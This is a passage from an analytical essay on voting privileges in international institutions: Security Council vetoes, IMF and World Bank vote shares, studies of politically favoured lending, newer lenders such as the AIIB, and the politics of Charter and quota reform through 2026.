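The last claim is broadly true. The Council had adopted 2,815 resolutions by January 2026, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026), and the permanent members had vetoed about a tenth as many proposals. The yearly figures also show far more adoptions than vetoes.

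| | Resolutions adopted | Draft resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57 | 1 |
| 2022 | 54 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 5 |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 |
| 2025 | 44 | 2 |

Many of the adopted resolutions renew existing missions and sanctions, so they shouldn't count as much as a demand to end a major war. But some of this routine work is valuable. Hathaway and Patrick cite research that found peacekeeping missions reduce killing, sexual violence and the chance that a war will restart. The number of resolutions has fallen every year since 2021, including in 2025, when there were fewer vetoes. Vetoes alone can't explain the decline, although veto threats might explain some of it.

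The Korean War resolutions, which the Council passed during the Soviet boycott, were one early test of the argument about great-power war. They recommended that members help South Korea repel an invasion by North Korea, a Soviet ally. By the end of 1950, American-led forces under the UN flag were fighting Chinese troops and, secretly, Soviet pilots. The United States would probably have fought without the resolutions. But the episode shows that a Council without a Soviet veto could put the UN on one side of a war between great powers, as the founders had feared.

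The danger of a Council-backed war against a major power is smaller than it looked in 1945 because, as Chesterman points out, no state ever agreed to put troops under the Council's command. The Council can authorise governments to fight but cannot make them, and few would volunteer to attack a country with nuclear weapons. The veto's protection against such a war is therefore partly redundant. The veto also blocks much more than the use of force, since none of the vetoed drafts on Syria, Ukraine or Gaza would have authorised force.

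Defenders of the veto can reply, as the sponsors did at San Francisco, that milder measures may lead to the use of force. Libya gives this argument some support, but the argument is a much weaker justification for vetoing aid convoys or a panel that writes reports.

The veto also does little to stop its holders from using force themselves. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It acted without the Council's authorisation because it expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto a resolution. Russia then proposed a resolution demanding that NATO stop, but it failed by 3 votes to 12. In June, though, Russia voted for the resolution that put Kosovo under UN administration and brought in a NATO-led force. Both sides still attended the Council, which helped them settle what came next.

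In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom wanted a further resolution before they invaded Iraq. France said it would veto one, but the sponsors had also failed to find nine votes, so the draft would probably have failed under majority voting as well. They withdrew it and invaded. Two months later they returned to the Council, which, with France voting in favour, recognised them as occupying powers and lifted most of the sanctions on Iraq.

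## What did weighted voting cost the IMF and the World Bank?

The IMF and the World Bank seldom deadlock over a loan the way the Security Council does over a war. The IMF's Executive Board can approve a loan by simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, and only major decisions need 70 or 85 percent of the votes. Critics of weighted voting mostly object to who makes the decisions and who gets the money.

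### Two complaints

One complaint is that lenders control decisions that borrowing countries have to live with. An IMF loan may require a government to cut spending or let its currency fall, and the people affected usually live in countries with few votes. Woodward calculated in 2007 that developed countries had 15 percent of the world's population and 60.4 percent of the IMF's votes. Luxembourg, with half a million people, had twice as many votes as Ethiopia, with 70 million.

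Lenders and borrowers were harder to tell apart in the early decades. In the 1960s the IMF lent heavily to the United Kingdom, which defended the pound until devaluing it in November 1967. A rich country that voted for harsh conditions could expect to face them itself. That is much less likely now. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, find that developing countries receive virtually all the money that global organisations pay out.

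The other complaint is that votes have not kept up with economic growth, especially China's. The two complaints need different remedies. Giving China more votes would bring voting shares closer to economic weight, but China is a major lender, so most borrowers would be as easy to outvote as before.

| | IMF votes | World output, market rates | World output, purchasing-power rates | World population |
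|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 26% | 15% | 4% |
| China | 6.1% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 4% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| India | 2.6% | 3.5% | 8% | 18% |
| Kenya | 0.14% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The output and population shares are rounded figures for 2024. China has too few votes by any of these measures. Its share of world output at market rates rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, and the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) finds a larger gap between output and votes for China than for any other member. India has slightly fewer votes than its output at market rates would give it, but it would have three times as many if votes followed output at purchasing-power rates, and almost seven times as many if they followed population.

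The United States also has fewer votes than its output at market rates justifies. The Congressional Research Service says the United States chose this, because a smaller share reduced what it had to pay and still let it block major decisions. Japan and Germany have more votes than either measure of output would give them. At the World Bank, Vestergaard and Wade found that China, India and Indonesia were markedly under-represented for the size of their economies, while many rich countries kept more influence than the size of their economies justified.

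These gaps affect countries' finances as well as their prestige. In 2021 the IMF created SDRs worth $650 billion to help countries through the Covid-19 pandemic. It distributes SDRs by quota, so nearly two-thirds went to the countries that issue the main reserve currencies, which least needed extra reserves. Those countries received more than ten times as much as all of Africa.

The dispute over shares also makes it harder for the IMF to raise permanent funds, because increasing quotas reopens the question of how many votes each member gets. Quotas supplied only 49 percent of the Fund's resources in 2019, according to Brookings' *The governance of the International Monetary Fund at age 75*. The rest came from temporary loans by members, which bring no votes. China has been willing to pay more even where the money brings little or no extra voting power, so it would probably pay more for votes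 as well.

### The price of a vote

Druschke and Nievas, two economists in Paris, built a database of more than 60 international organisations, starting with the League of Nations in 1920. It records who paid, who held the votes and, for most of them, who received the money. They digitised many of the figures from old annual reports.

One measure of the price of a vote is the contribution a country must make to get 1 percent of an institution's votes, as a share of its GDP. When countries are ranked by income per person and divided into five groups, each with a fifth of the world's population, a vote at the IMF costs the poorest group 26 times as much as the richest. At the World Bank, it costs the poorest group about 21 times as much.

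These figures sound like price discrimination, but they come almost entirely from differences in the size of economies. Gu and Liu (2022), in *Shareholding Formulas in International Financial Institutions*, put total IMF quotas at 477 billion SDRs, so 1 percent of the votes costs roughly $7 billion. That is 7 percent of GDP for a country with an economy of $100 billion and 0.07 percent for one with an economy of $10 trillion. In the formula that Druschke and Nievas derive, the price is

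*G* / *Y*

where *G* is the institution's budget and *Y* is the country's GDP. A country with twice the GDP pays half the price. Since the five groups have equal populations, the ratio of 26 mostly restates how much richer the top fifth of the world is than the bottom fifth.

Small members pay less for each vote than large ones. Each vote costs the United States about 100,000 SDRs, while Tuvalu pays about 2,400 because nearly all of its votes are basic votes. Druschke and Nievas accept that rich countries do not get more votes per dollar, but they object to selling votes at all when countries have such different incomes. Another of their figures illustrates this objection better: a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times as much voting power behind them at the IMF as a citizen of a poor one.

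They also found, more surprisingly, that poorer countries have contributed a larger share of their GDP than the richest countries have to both the IMF and the World Bank's original lending arm. At the UN, where votes do not depend on money, the richest countries now contribute the larger share of their GDP.

The comparison with the UN is a little unfair to the IMF. UN dues are an annual expense, while a quota is mostly a deposit in the member's own currency and also gives the member the right to borrow. Quotas that are large relative to a country's GDP are also partly a favour. The generous quotas of African countries, for example, raised their contributions but also their votes and the amount they could borrow.

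Druschke and Nievas use a small model to show the problem with tying votes to payments. Suppose a rich and a poor country pay 60 and 40 percent of an institution's budget. If they have equal votes, they can agree to move to 70 and 30 without changing who controls the institution. If votes follow payments, the same change cuts the poor country's votes by a quarter and makes the next reform harder for it to win.

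The UN separates payments from votes, so it can shift the financial burden among members without changing their voting power. It sets a minimum contribution for every member, which weighed heavily on very small economies. In 1989 the ten smallest paid about 17 times as large a share of their GDP as the G7 did. In 1998 the minimum fell from 0.01 percent of the budget to 0.001 percent, and these countries kept their votes in the General Assembly.

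### Who gets the loans

In the same database, the money appears to go disproportionately to allies of the large shareholders. Druschke and Nievas compared developing countries in the same year, adjusting for GDP and population. Those in a defence alliance with a G7 member received about 80 percent more from the World Bank's original arm than other countries did, and 177 percent more from the IMF. Druschke and Nievas found no such pattern at the UN for countries allied with permanent members of the Security Council.

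They also counted agreements on matters such as research, student exchanges and the environment. Each extra agreement with a G7 country in the previous five years was associated with 1.7 percent more lending from the World Bank's original arm and 3.1 percent more from the IMF.

Some of their totals are less striking than they look. Between 2010 and 2023, two-thirds of IMF lending went to countries in the top quarter for such agreements, although these countries had only 6 percent of the developing world's people. But the 6 percent apparently counts only aligned countries that borrowed, and the IMF lends to relatively few countries at once. At the World Bank's original arm, which lends to China and India, the corresponding countries received 70 percent of the money and had 52 percent of the people.

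Alliances might also be correlated with borrowing for reasons unrelated to favouritism. Most of Latin America has been allied with the United States since the Rio Treaty of 1947, and the region has had many debt crises. A government that opens its economy may both sign agreements with rich countries and become a better credit risk. Loans could also lead to agreements instead of the other way round.

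To control for fixed differences between countries, Druschke and Nievas compared each country with itself over time. Agreements with the G7 still predicted more lending from the World Bank and the IMF. But agreements with permanent members of the Security Council now predicted more UN money too, which weakens the contrast between weighted and equal votes.

Druschke and Nievas's best test uses elections. If large shareholders reward friendly governments, lending should fall when such a government loses office. The test covers the five years before and after elections that changed the government. It compares countries whose outgoing government had been in the top quarter for agreements with the G7 to all the others. After the election, lending from the World Bank's original arm fell by about 36 percent in the first group relative to the second.

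In that version of the test, much of the difference came from rising loans to the second group. In the paper's preferred version, which averages the years before and after each election, the relative fall is 33 percent and seems to have come from lower lending to the first group. Neither version checks whether the new government was less friendly than the old one, and this omission would tend to hide an effect.

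For the IMF, the estimated effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it was in the direction of more lending after a friendly government lost. Druschke and Nievas reasonably point out that IMF loans come in bursts during crises, so an effect would be hard to detect. They describe their results as evidence of systematic patterns, not as strictly causal. On this evidence, the case for favouritism is stronger at the World Bank than at the IMF, even though the simple comparison of allies with other countries shows a larger difference at the IMF.

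Even if favouritism exists, weighted voting may not cause it. The International Development Association, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, also gives donors most of the votes. Countries eligible for its money hold about a fifth, and its board has the same directors as the original bank's. Yet Druschke and Nievas found no reliable link between alliances and its lending. The Association divides its money largely by a formula based on population, income and a rating of how well each country is governed. The absence of a link may be because very poor countries matter less to the G7, but the result suggests that an allocation rule can limit favouritism without changing how votes are weighted.

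### The United States and its friends

The suspicion of favouritism is much older than this database, and a recent episode shows why it persists. In September 2025 the party of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, lost a provincial election, and investors began to sell Argentine assets. US Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly promised support on 22 September. The next day Trump did the same, and the World Bank announced that it would speed up its own support. The Bank may have been planning to do so anyway, and a single case can't settle the question, so researchers have looked for patterns across many loans.

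In *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999), Strom Thacker examined IMF lending to developing countries from 1985 to 1994. He measured how often each government voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly on questions that the State Department considered important. Governments that moved towards the American position were more likely to receive an IMF loan. This movement predicted loans more consistently than a government's initial closeness to the United States, as one would expect if the United States were rewarding new friends. The main objection is that a new government may change its foreign and economic policies together. Many governments did so as the Cold War ended, and the IMF could have been responding to the economic reforms.

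The IMF pays out loans in instalments and can suspend payments if a government breaks its promises. In *Lending Credibility* (2002), Randall Stone followed 26 post-communist countries through the 1990s and used American aid as a sign of how much each mattered to Washington. Countries that received more aid had shorter suspensions. Their governments could therefore expect payments to resume quickly, which made the IMF's conditions less credible where the United States cared most about the outcome.

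Stone's result is harder than Thacker's to explain by a country's economic merits, because it concerns governments that had already failed to meet the conditions of their loans. However, the countries that mattered most to the United States often mattered to other members too. Russia's collapse would have damaged its neighbours and put nuclear weapons at risk, so other members might also have wanted leniency.

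Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found a cleverer way to separate politics from economics. Countries in the same regional group often take turns holding an elected seat on the Security Council, so a country's political value rises during its two-year term for reasons that usually have little to do with its economy. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009), which covers 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that countries were more likely to have an IMF programme while they held a seat. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined up to 314 loan programmes from 1992 to 2008 and found that Council members received about 30 percent fewer conditions.

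Larger and better-connected countries win election to the Council more often, and a government with a seat may ask for a loan more confidently. But it is hard to see why two years on the Council would make a country need fewer economic conditions. The Council findings are the most convincing of the three sets of findings that politics affects IMF lending.

How the influence works is less clear. The United States can't approve a loan alone with its 16.5 percent of the votes, and the whole G7 has only about 41 percent. Other rich countries may go along because they too want votes on the Council, or because they expect the same favour later. The IMF's staff may also avoid proposing terms that its largest member would dislike. An institution with equal votes but an equally dominant member might show some of the same bias.

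### Lenders of their own

Governments that disliked their position at the IMF and the World Bank have set up alternatives. Asian governments began doing so after the financial crisis of 1997–98, when Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea accepted IMF conditions that many people there considered humiliating. Japan proposed a separate Asian fund, but the United States opposed it. In 2000 China, Japan, South Korea and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in Chiang Mai, Thailand, to lend one another foreign currency in an emergency. They later combined these promises into a single arrangement, now worth $240 billion.

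In the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation, a regional lending arrangement, China (including Hong Kong) and Japan each promised 32 percent of the money but have only 28.4 percent of the votes. The ASEAN countries together promised 20 percent and also have 28.4 percent of the votes. Loans need two-thirds of the votes, so neither China nor Japan can block one alone. But a member can draw only 40 percent of its allowance unless it also has an IMF programme. The Asian lenders evidently still wanted borrowers to face conditions, and preferred that the IMF impose them. No member drew on the arrangement in its first fifteen years.

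Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa went further towards equality when they founded the New Development Bank in 2014. Each subscribed $10 billion and received a fifth of the votes, and no founder has a veto. By the measure that Druschke and Nievas use, however, the same vote cost South Africa nearly fifty times as much as it cost China, because South Africa's subscription was about 2.5 percent of its current GDP and China's was about 0.05 percent. Equal contributions also limit a bank's size to what its poorest founder can afford.

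The Congressional Research Service writes that many observers think China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in 2016, partly because it was dissatisfied with its votes in other institutions. According to Gu and Liu, the AIIB's Asian and Pacific members, with Russia, hold 75 percent of its capital and divide it according to GDP, which gives China about 31 percent of all the capital. About 85 percent of the votes are allocated by shares of capital, so China gets about 26.4 percent of all votes from its capital. Another 12 percent are basic votes, more than twice the proportion at the IMF, and the founding members divide the remaining 3 percent.

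The AIIB's most important decisions need 75 percent of the votes, so China, which had complained about the American blocking share, can block them alone. The United States and Japan have not joined, and they would struggle to dilute China's share if they did. Gu and Liu point out that latecomers can take only the capital that earlier members left over. Some is left over because not all founders wanted their full share. Brazil was entitled to 31,810 shares but took 50, partly because its government was short of money.

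| Lender | Votes of the largest members | Can one member block major decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | United States 16.5% | Yes, the United States |
| Chiang Mai arrangement | China and Japan 28.4% each | Not loans, but basic changes need consensus |
| New Development Bank | Five founders, initially 20% each | No |
| AIIB | China 26.4% | Yes, China |

These lenders have not replaced the older ones. China still borrows from the World Bank, and all the countries that founded the three alternatives remain in the IMF. The AIIB has also faced distrust. In 2023 its communications director, a Canadian, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada has suspended its participation indefinitely.

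### The lenders' defence

Defenders of weighted voting argue that countries will lend large sums only to an institution they can supervise. If borrowers had a majority, they could vote themselves easy terms, and lenders would stop contributing. Gu and Liu argue similarly that votes should broadly follow economic weight because such institutions depend on their members' continuing financial support.

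The early African Development Bank supports the argument, since it had trouble raising private capital while it kept rich countries outside Africa from joining. Lenders' confidence also matters greatly to newer banks with different voting rules. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the New Development Bank and the AIIB both put new business in Russia on hold, although Russia had an equal vote in the New Development Bank and was the AIIB's third-largest shareholder. Both banks raise money from international investors and needed to keep their confidence.

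Druschke and Nievas answer that rich countries also fund the UN, where larger contributions do not bring more votes. But the compulsory contributions they have in mind come to only about 0.016 percent of world GDP. Much of the UN's other funding is voluntary, and donors can specify how an agency must spend it, so they have less need to control the agency's votes.

The defence is therefore reasonable, but it does not justify all of the present system. A lender that wants its money back should insist on good policies from every borrower. If it shortens suspensions for its allies and removes conditions for countries with a seat on the Security Council, it is using its votes or its influence for something other than getting repaid. The need to reassure lenders also does not explain why China has so few votes, since China has $3.5 trillion in foreign exchange reserves, more than any other country,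 and could contribute far more than it does.

Some governments have other reasons for limiting China's share. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Chinese officials pressed the World Bank to improve their country's position in a business ranking and blocked a report on state-owned companies. These are serious concerns, though China apparently did both with about 6 percent of the votes or less. Nordquist and Christoph (2024) write in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* that the United States and Japan are reluctant to increase China's role substantially. They warn that the outcome of the quota review due in 2028 will look illegitimate if it leaves the formula and the vote shares unchanged.

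Brookings, a Washington research institute, supports weighted voting but argues that the current weights are wrong. It says that giving India and Vanuatu the same vote would be undemocratic, and that weights can change as economies do, while the Security Council's vetoes stay with the winners of 1945. It also defends the 85 percent threshold, because the United States, and perhaps China, would not let the system work without a way to block major decisions. It proposes giving population a modest weight in the quota formula and requiring governments to follow the formula, which in 2019 would have given China about twice its actual quota.

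This answers China's complaint much better than it answers Kenya's. If votes exactly matched output at market rates, Kenya would have about 0.1 percent of them, slightly less than it has now. Even at purchasing-power rates it would have only 0.2 percent, and it would still have to accept whatever conditions the lenders' majority attached to its next loan.

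## Can the privileges be changed when power shifts?

The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, many of which were colonies when the great powers negotiated the Charter. The United Kingdom and France still have their vetoes, although they have lost their empires. India, the world's most populous country, must win an election for each term it serves on the Security Council. Voting shares at the IMF have changed somewhat more. At Intelsat, the satellite organisation, the United States gave up its majority of the votes less than nine years after obtaining it. These differences depend partly on how the founders granted the privileges. The UN Charter names the permanent members, the IMF links votes to quotas that it reviews regularly, and Intelsat's first members agreed on temporary terms.

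### Amending the Charter

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, currently 129 states, must vote for an amendment. Two-thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. If the Assembly voted to give the United Kingdom's permanent seat to India, the British government could block the amendment by not ratifying it, even if every other government did. Protecting a rule against change is called entrenchment, and in this case the states that benefit from the rule can veto its amendment.

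The support of a permanent member's government may not be enough either, since 34 American senators could stop an amendment that the president wants.

Permanent members can also block changes proposed by a review conference under Article 109 of the UN Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call a conference, and no permanent member can veto the call. But any changes the conference recommends need the same ratification as other amendments, including by every permanent member.

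At San Francisco, the smaller states had secured a promise that the question of a Charter review conference would come up automatically at the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955. According to Sharei's *Reviving Article 109*, the Assembly decided that November to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed the following month, although the Soviet Union voted against and France abstained. The Assembly asked a committee open to every member to choose a date and place. It renewed the committee's mandate six times by 1965, but the committee never agreed on a date. In 1967 the Assembly kept the committee without giving it another deadline.

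Sharei, who wants governments to hold the conference now, argues that the 1955 decision is still valid. That may be right in law, but governments did not act on it in the first twelve years. They had little reason to hold a conference whose proposals any permanent member could reject.

### The enlargement of 1965

The permanent members have accepted one change to the Security Council's size. The UN's membership had more than doubled by the mid-1960s, mostly through decolonisation, and the new members wanted more seats. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and the United Kingdom abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment, which the US Senate approved by 71 votes to 0. It took effect on 31 August 1965.

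Sharei concludes that a permanent member can still ratify an amendment it opposed in the Assembly. President Lyndon Johnson told the Senate that the UN's growth justified a larger Council. Sharei thinks the Soviet government relied on the UN to manage crises with the United States and did not want to stand alone against nearly every other member.

This is a fair reading of what happened in 1965, but the enlargement took nobody's veto away. The permanent members had previously needed the votes of two of the six elected members to pass a resolution, and now they needed four of ten. This made it somewhat harder for them to pass their own proposals, but they could block others' as easily as before. The episode suggests that they might again accept more elected seats under pressure, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would give up their vetoes or share them.

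### Changes without an amendment

Some of the most important changes to the Council were made without amending the Charter. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a proposal to investigate Francisco Franco's government in Spain. The other members treated the proposal as adopted, although Article 27 calls for the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. The abstention became a precedent, even though Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had insisted that it should not.

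South Africa challenged the practice after the Council asked the International Court of Justice in 1970 for an opinion on South Africa's occupation of Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had abstained. The court rejected this argument in 1971, pointing out that the UN's members had generally accepted the practice. The change had been easy to accept because any permanent member could still block a decision by voting no, and could now also let one pass without endorsing it.

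The Nationalist government kept China's seat after losing the civil war and retreating to Taiwan in 1949. In October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the government in Beijing as China's only representative. The United States opposed this but could not veto it, because the Assembly was deciding who represented an existing member, and no state has a veto there.

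Russia took over the Soviet seat with even less formality. In December 1991 President Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General that Russia, with the support of most other former Soviet republics, would continue the Soviet Union's membership. No government objected at the time, and neither the Council nor the Assembly voted. Ukraine has questioned the succession without success since Russia's invasion in 2022. The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics among the permanent members.

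The Chinese succession made the Council much more representative of real power, since the Nationalists governed only a small fraction of China's people. Russia kept a full veto with about half of the Soviet population. In both cases the seat went to a government that could plausibly claim to represent the state that already held it, which India can't do for any existing seat.

### Restraints on the veto

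Other reforms leave the veto in place and try to make it less effective or more embarrassing to use. In November 1950 the United States persuaded the General Assembly to adopt a procedure called Uniting for Peace. If a veto prevents the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend measures, including the use of force. A majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council can call this emergency session. The Council's vote is procedural, so no member can veto it.

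The first two such sessions, in November 1956, had very different results. After the United Kingdom and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and the British and French withdrew from Egypt. In the same month the Assembly demanded that Soviet troops leave Hungary, but they stayed. The United States had put heavy financial pressure on the United Kingdom over Suez but was not prepared to fight the Soviet Union over Hungary. The procedure lets the Assembly act despite a veto in the Council, but it doesn't give the Assembly the power to enforce its recommendations, as the session on Ukraine showed again in 2022.

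The Uniting for Peace procedure helps whoever has a majority in the General Assembly. In 1950 that was usually the United States. Since 1997 other states have repeatedly used an emergency session to get around American vetoes that protect Israel.

A newer rule, Resolution 76/262 of April 2022, normally requires the Assembly to debate any veto by a permanent member within ten working days. Geo News reports that the Assembly had held 21 such meetings by late October 2026. Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, has argued that these debates make a veto against a broad majority harder to justify and more damaging to a permanent member's reputation. This is plausible, but the early record is discouraging. Permanent members cast eight vetoes in 2024, more than in any year since 1986.

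France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to promise not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities. According to Sharei, 118 states supported the proposal by May 2026, after 11 African countries joined, but France is the only permanent member to make the promise. France has not used its veto since 1989, so it gives up little by promising. The pledge would matter most for the United States, Russia and China, and it will have no effect unless they make it.

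### The positions in 2026

Governments have been negotiating in the General Assembly since 2009 over the Security Council's membership. India, Brazil, Germany and Japan, known as the Group of Four, each want a permanent seat. India's ambassador made their case in a 2022 debate, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Hears Renewed Appeals for Substantive Security Council Reform*. She argued that the Council can't be legitimate or effective unless it is representative, and complained that the negotiators still had no draft text to work from. The four have been flexible about the veto, proposing in a 2005 draft resolution that new permanent members should not use it until a review fifteen years later.

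African states want two permanent seats and five elected ones on the Security Council. They now have three elected seats. Their main reason is that no African country has a permanent seat, although the continent has 54 UN members and about 1.6 billion people. *A Permanent Seat at the Table of Power* (Magome, 2026) reports that African leaders pressed this demand again in New York in September 2026. Kenya's president, William Ruto, said that the equality the Assembly proclaims "ends at the doors of the security council". The African Union would prefer to abolish the veto, but insists that new permanent members should have it for as long as the old ones do.

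Italy and Pakistan lead a group called Uniting for Consensus that opposes any new permanent members. Geo News' *Pakistan calls for abolition of veto power, opposes new permanent UNSC seats* reports that Ahmad, speaking for the group during the 2026 talks, argued that new permanent seats would create "new centers of privilege" and that more vetoes would make deadlock worse. The group proposes more elected members, some with longer terms and the right to stand again, so a country would have to keep the confidence of other states to keep its seat. Its 2022 plan was to add nine of these longer-term seats and two ordinary ones, which would bring the Council to 26 members.

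The risk of deadlock is a strong argument against giving new members a veto. If each veto-holder independently had a 5 percent chance of blocking a proposal, adding the Group of Four and two African states to the present five would cut the share of proposals that avoid a veto from 77 to 57 percent. But this argument does not apply to permanent seats without a veto, which Uniting for Consensus also opposes. Its leaders have other reasons to object, since a permanent seat for India would put Pakistan at a disadvantage, and a seat for Germany would leave Italy as the only large western European power without one.

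The permanent members don't agree on who should join them. In 2022 the United Kingdom supported seats for every member of the Group of Four and for Africa. In September 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, backed India and Brazil but ruled out Germany and Japan (ETV Bharat, 2026). He also said that reform must not reduce the present permanent members' rights. In 2024 the United States, then under Biden, supported two permanent African seats without a veto.

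So reformers have to agree on a list that 129 states will vote for, and then get every permanent member to accept every country on it. Because the Group of Four has campaigned together, Russia's objection to Germany and Japan is also a problem for India and Brazil.

### The IMF's five-yearly reviews

The IMF's treaty doesn't reserve the largest quotas for particular countries. The Board of Governors must review quotas at least every five years, so a country whose economy has grown can regularly ask for more votes. But a review can end without any change, because changing a quota requires 85 percent of the votes and the consent of the member concerned.

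Shares have therefore moved mainly when the Fund needed more money. The IMF's *Quota Distribution* (2003), a staff paper, explains that members accept a smaller share more easily as part of a general increase in quotas that also benefits them. Suppose one country has 5 percent of quotas and deserves 10 percent. If total quotas stay at 100, the other members have to give up 5 of their 95. If the total rises to 150, the country can go from 5 to 15 while the others go from 95 to 135. The country then has its 10 percent, and the other members have larger quotas and can borrow more. Their share of the votes still falls, but a finance minister can defend that at home more easily than a cut in the country's quota.

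The United States has accepted several reductions in its share of the votes, from about 32 percent when the Fund opened to 16.5 percent now. It can still block important decisions because the threshold for them rose. At first, changes in quotas and most amendments to the treaty needed 80 percent of the votes. In 1969 members raised the threshold for quota changes in a general review to 85 percent. The six countries of the European Economic Community had also wanted a higher threshold for important decisions, so that they could block one by voting together.

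By the late 1970s, the American share of IMF votes was approaching 20 percent, and below that level the United States could not have blocked an amendment alone. An amendment that took effect in 1978 raised the required majority from 80 to 85 percent. The World Bank made the same change in 1989, as the American share there was falling below 20 percent. Other countries gained votes, but the United States kept its power to block amendments. Its IMF share is now only 1.5 percentage points above the level it needs to do so, which gives it a reason to resist any further large reduction.

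### Waiting for Congress

The IMF's members last agreed on a significant shift in quota shares in 2010. The package would double total quotas and move about 6 percentage points to large emerging economies. China's share of the votes would rise from under 4 percent to about 6 percent, making it the third-largest member. The package also included a treaty amendment that would have members elect all the directors on the Executive Board. The amendment needed 85 percent of the votes, and the quota increases could not take effect without it.

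President Barack Obama's administration had helped negotiate the reform but could not get it through Congress, where many Republicans objected to the money or to the IMF itself. Other IMF members had consented, and the Fund kept extending the deadline. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas Under the Fourteenth* (2015), dated 17 December, proposed another six months. Congress approved the reform the next day as part of a large spending bill, and it took effect in January 2016. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China had founded in the meantime, opened that month.

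A reform can fail even if the American administration supports it, because Congress must also approve it. The delay did the United States little harm, since it kept its old share of the votes in the meantime. Nordquist and Christoph think Congress also limits future reforms, because it would oppose any change that removed the American veto.

### A larger Fund with the same shares

The next review, the fifteenth, ended in 2020 without changing quotas. The sixteenth produced an agreement in December 2023 to raise every quota by 50 percent. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal 2026) gives the new total as about 715 billion SDRs, up from 476 billion. Since every quota grows at the same rate, no member gains or loses votes relative to the others.

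The United States had proposed this. DT Next's *The IMF files* quotes Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, as saying that without a new formula any other increase would mean "arbitrarily picking winners and losers". Her argument is not quite convincing, because the Fund already had a formula, which gave China a much larger quota. Mark Sobel, a former Treasury official, explained more bluntly that voting shares always add up to 100 percent and no country wants to lose share so that another can gain it.

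TRENDS MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat* reports that IMF members enlarged the Executive Board from 24 seats to 25 to give sub-Saharan Africa a third director. As with the enlargement of the Security Council, members found it easier to agree on an extra seat than on a transfer of power.

Even the equal increase has not taken effect. It needs the consent of members with at least 85 percent of total quotas (IMF 2025). The United States has 17.4 percent, so the others can't reach the threshold without it. In May 2026 the Executive Board extended the deadline for consent again, to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas under the Sixteenth*, 2026). In mid-October Bessent said the administration was still working to get Congress's approval (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*).

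Members postponed the argument about quota shares until the seventeenth review. They first asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches to the issue by June 2025, including a new formula. In April 2025 they asked instead for general principles, which *Chair's Statement* (Aljadaan, 2025) calls a first step towards agreement. The board produced these a year later (IMF, 2026). Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, reform should be gradual, no single review should change any member's share excessively, and the poorest members should keep their shares.

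China can cite the first of these principles, and any country that expects to lose votes can cite the others. Brazil has pressed for "concrete progress" on redistribution in the next review. Bessent has said that any realignment should reflect economic weight but must follow a new formula. A country that dislikes the likely result could therefore delay it by disputing the formula.

The Fund's need for money puts less pressure on members than it once did, because it can borrow from them without giving them votes. Context.ph describes a plan to reduce these loans once the quota increase takes effect, so that total lending capacity stays about the same. In October 2026 Bessent said the IMF had enough resources for its mission. If that is true, countries that want more votes have less to offer in return.

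### The World Bank's shareholding review

The World Bank also reviews its members' shares about every five years. China's share is still less than half what the Bank's formula suggests, even though China was the fifth-largest donor to the International Development Association after its latest pledge, of $1.5 billion. The Business Times' *China's funding of development institutions up sharply* reports that officials from the United States and other Western countries have slowed changes that would increase China's share. They say that members have not reached a consensus and that China is not transparent enough.

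Some members have tried to separate the poorest countries' votes from the argument over China. At an October 2025 meeting on the latest review, the British development minister, Jenny Chapman, said that 24 low-income countries together held 1.4 percent of the Bank's shares, while the six largest shareholders held 40 percent. She asked for concrete proposals by the following spring to give low-income countries more votes (Chapman 2025, *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025, Development Committee plenary*). This ought to be one of the easier changes to agree on, because doubling the 24 countries' share would reduce the other members' combined share by only 1.4 percentage points.

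Nordquist and Christoph recommend adjusting shares automatically and gradually to follow economic data, with independent experts checking the figures. Members would not need a new political agreement every time China's economy grew, but they would still have to agree to the rule itself, and the United States would have to accept in advance that it might eventually lose its blocking share. They argue that gradual change would suit the United States better than a sudden loss of influence later, though this seems more likely to persuade a government planning for 2050 than one facing an election in two years.

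### Intelsat's temporary terms

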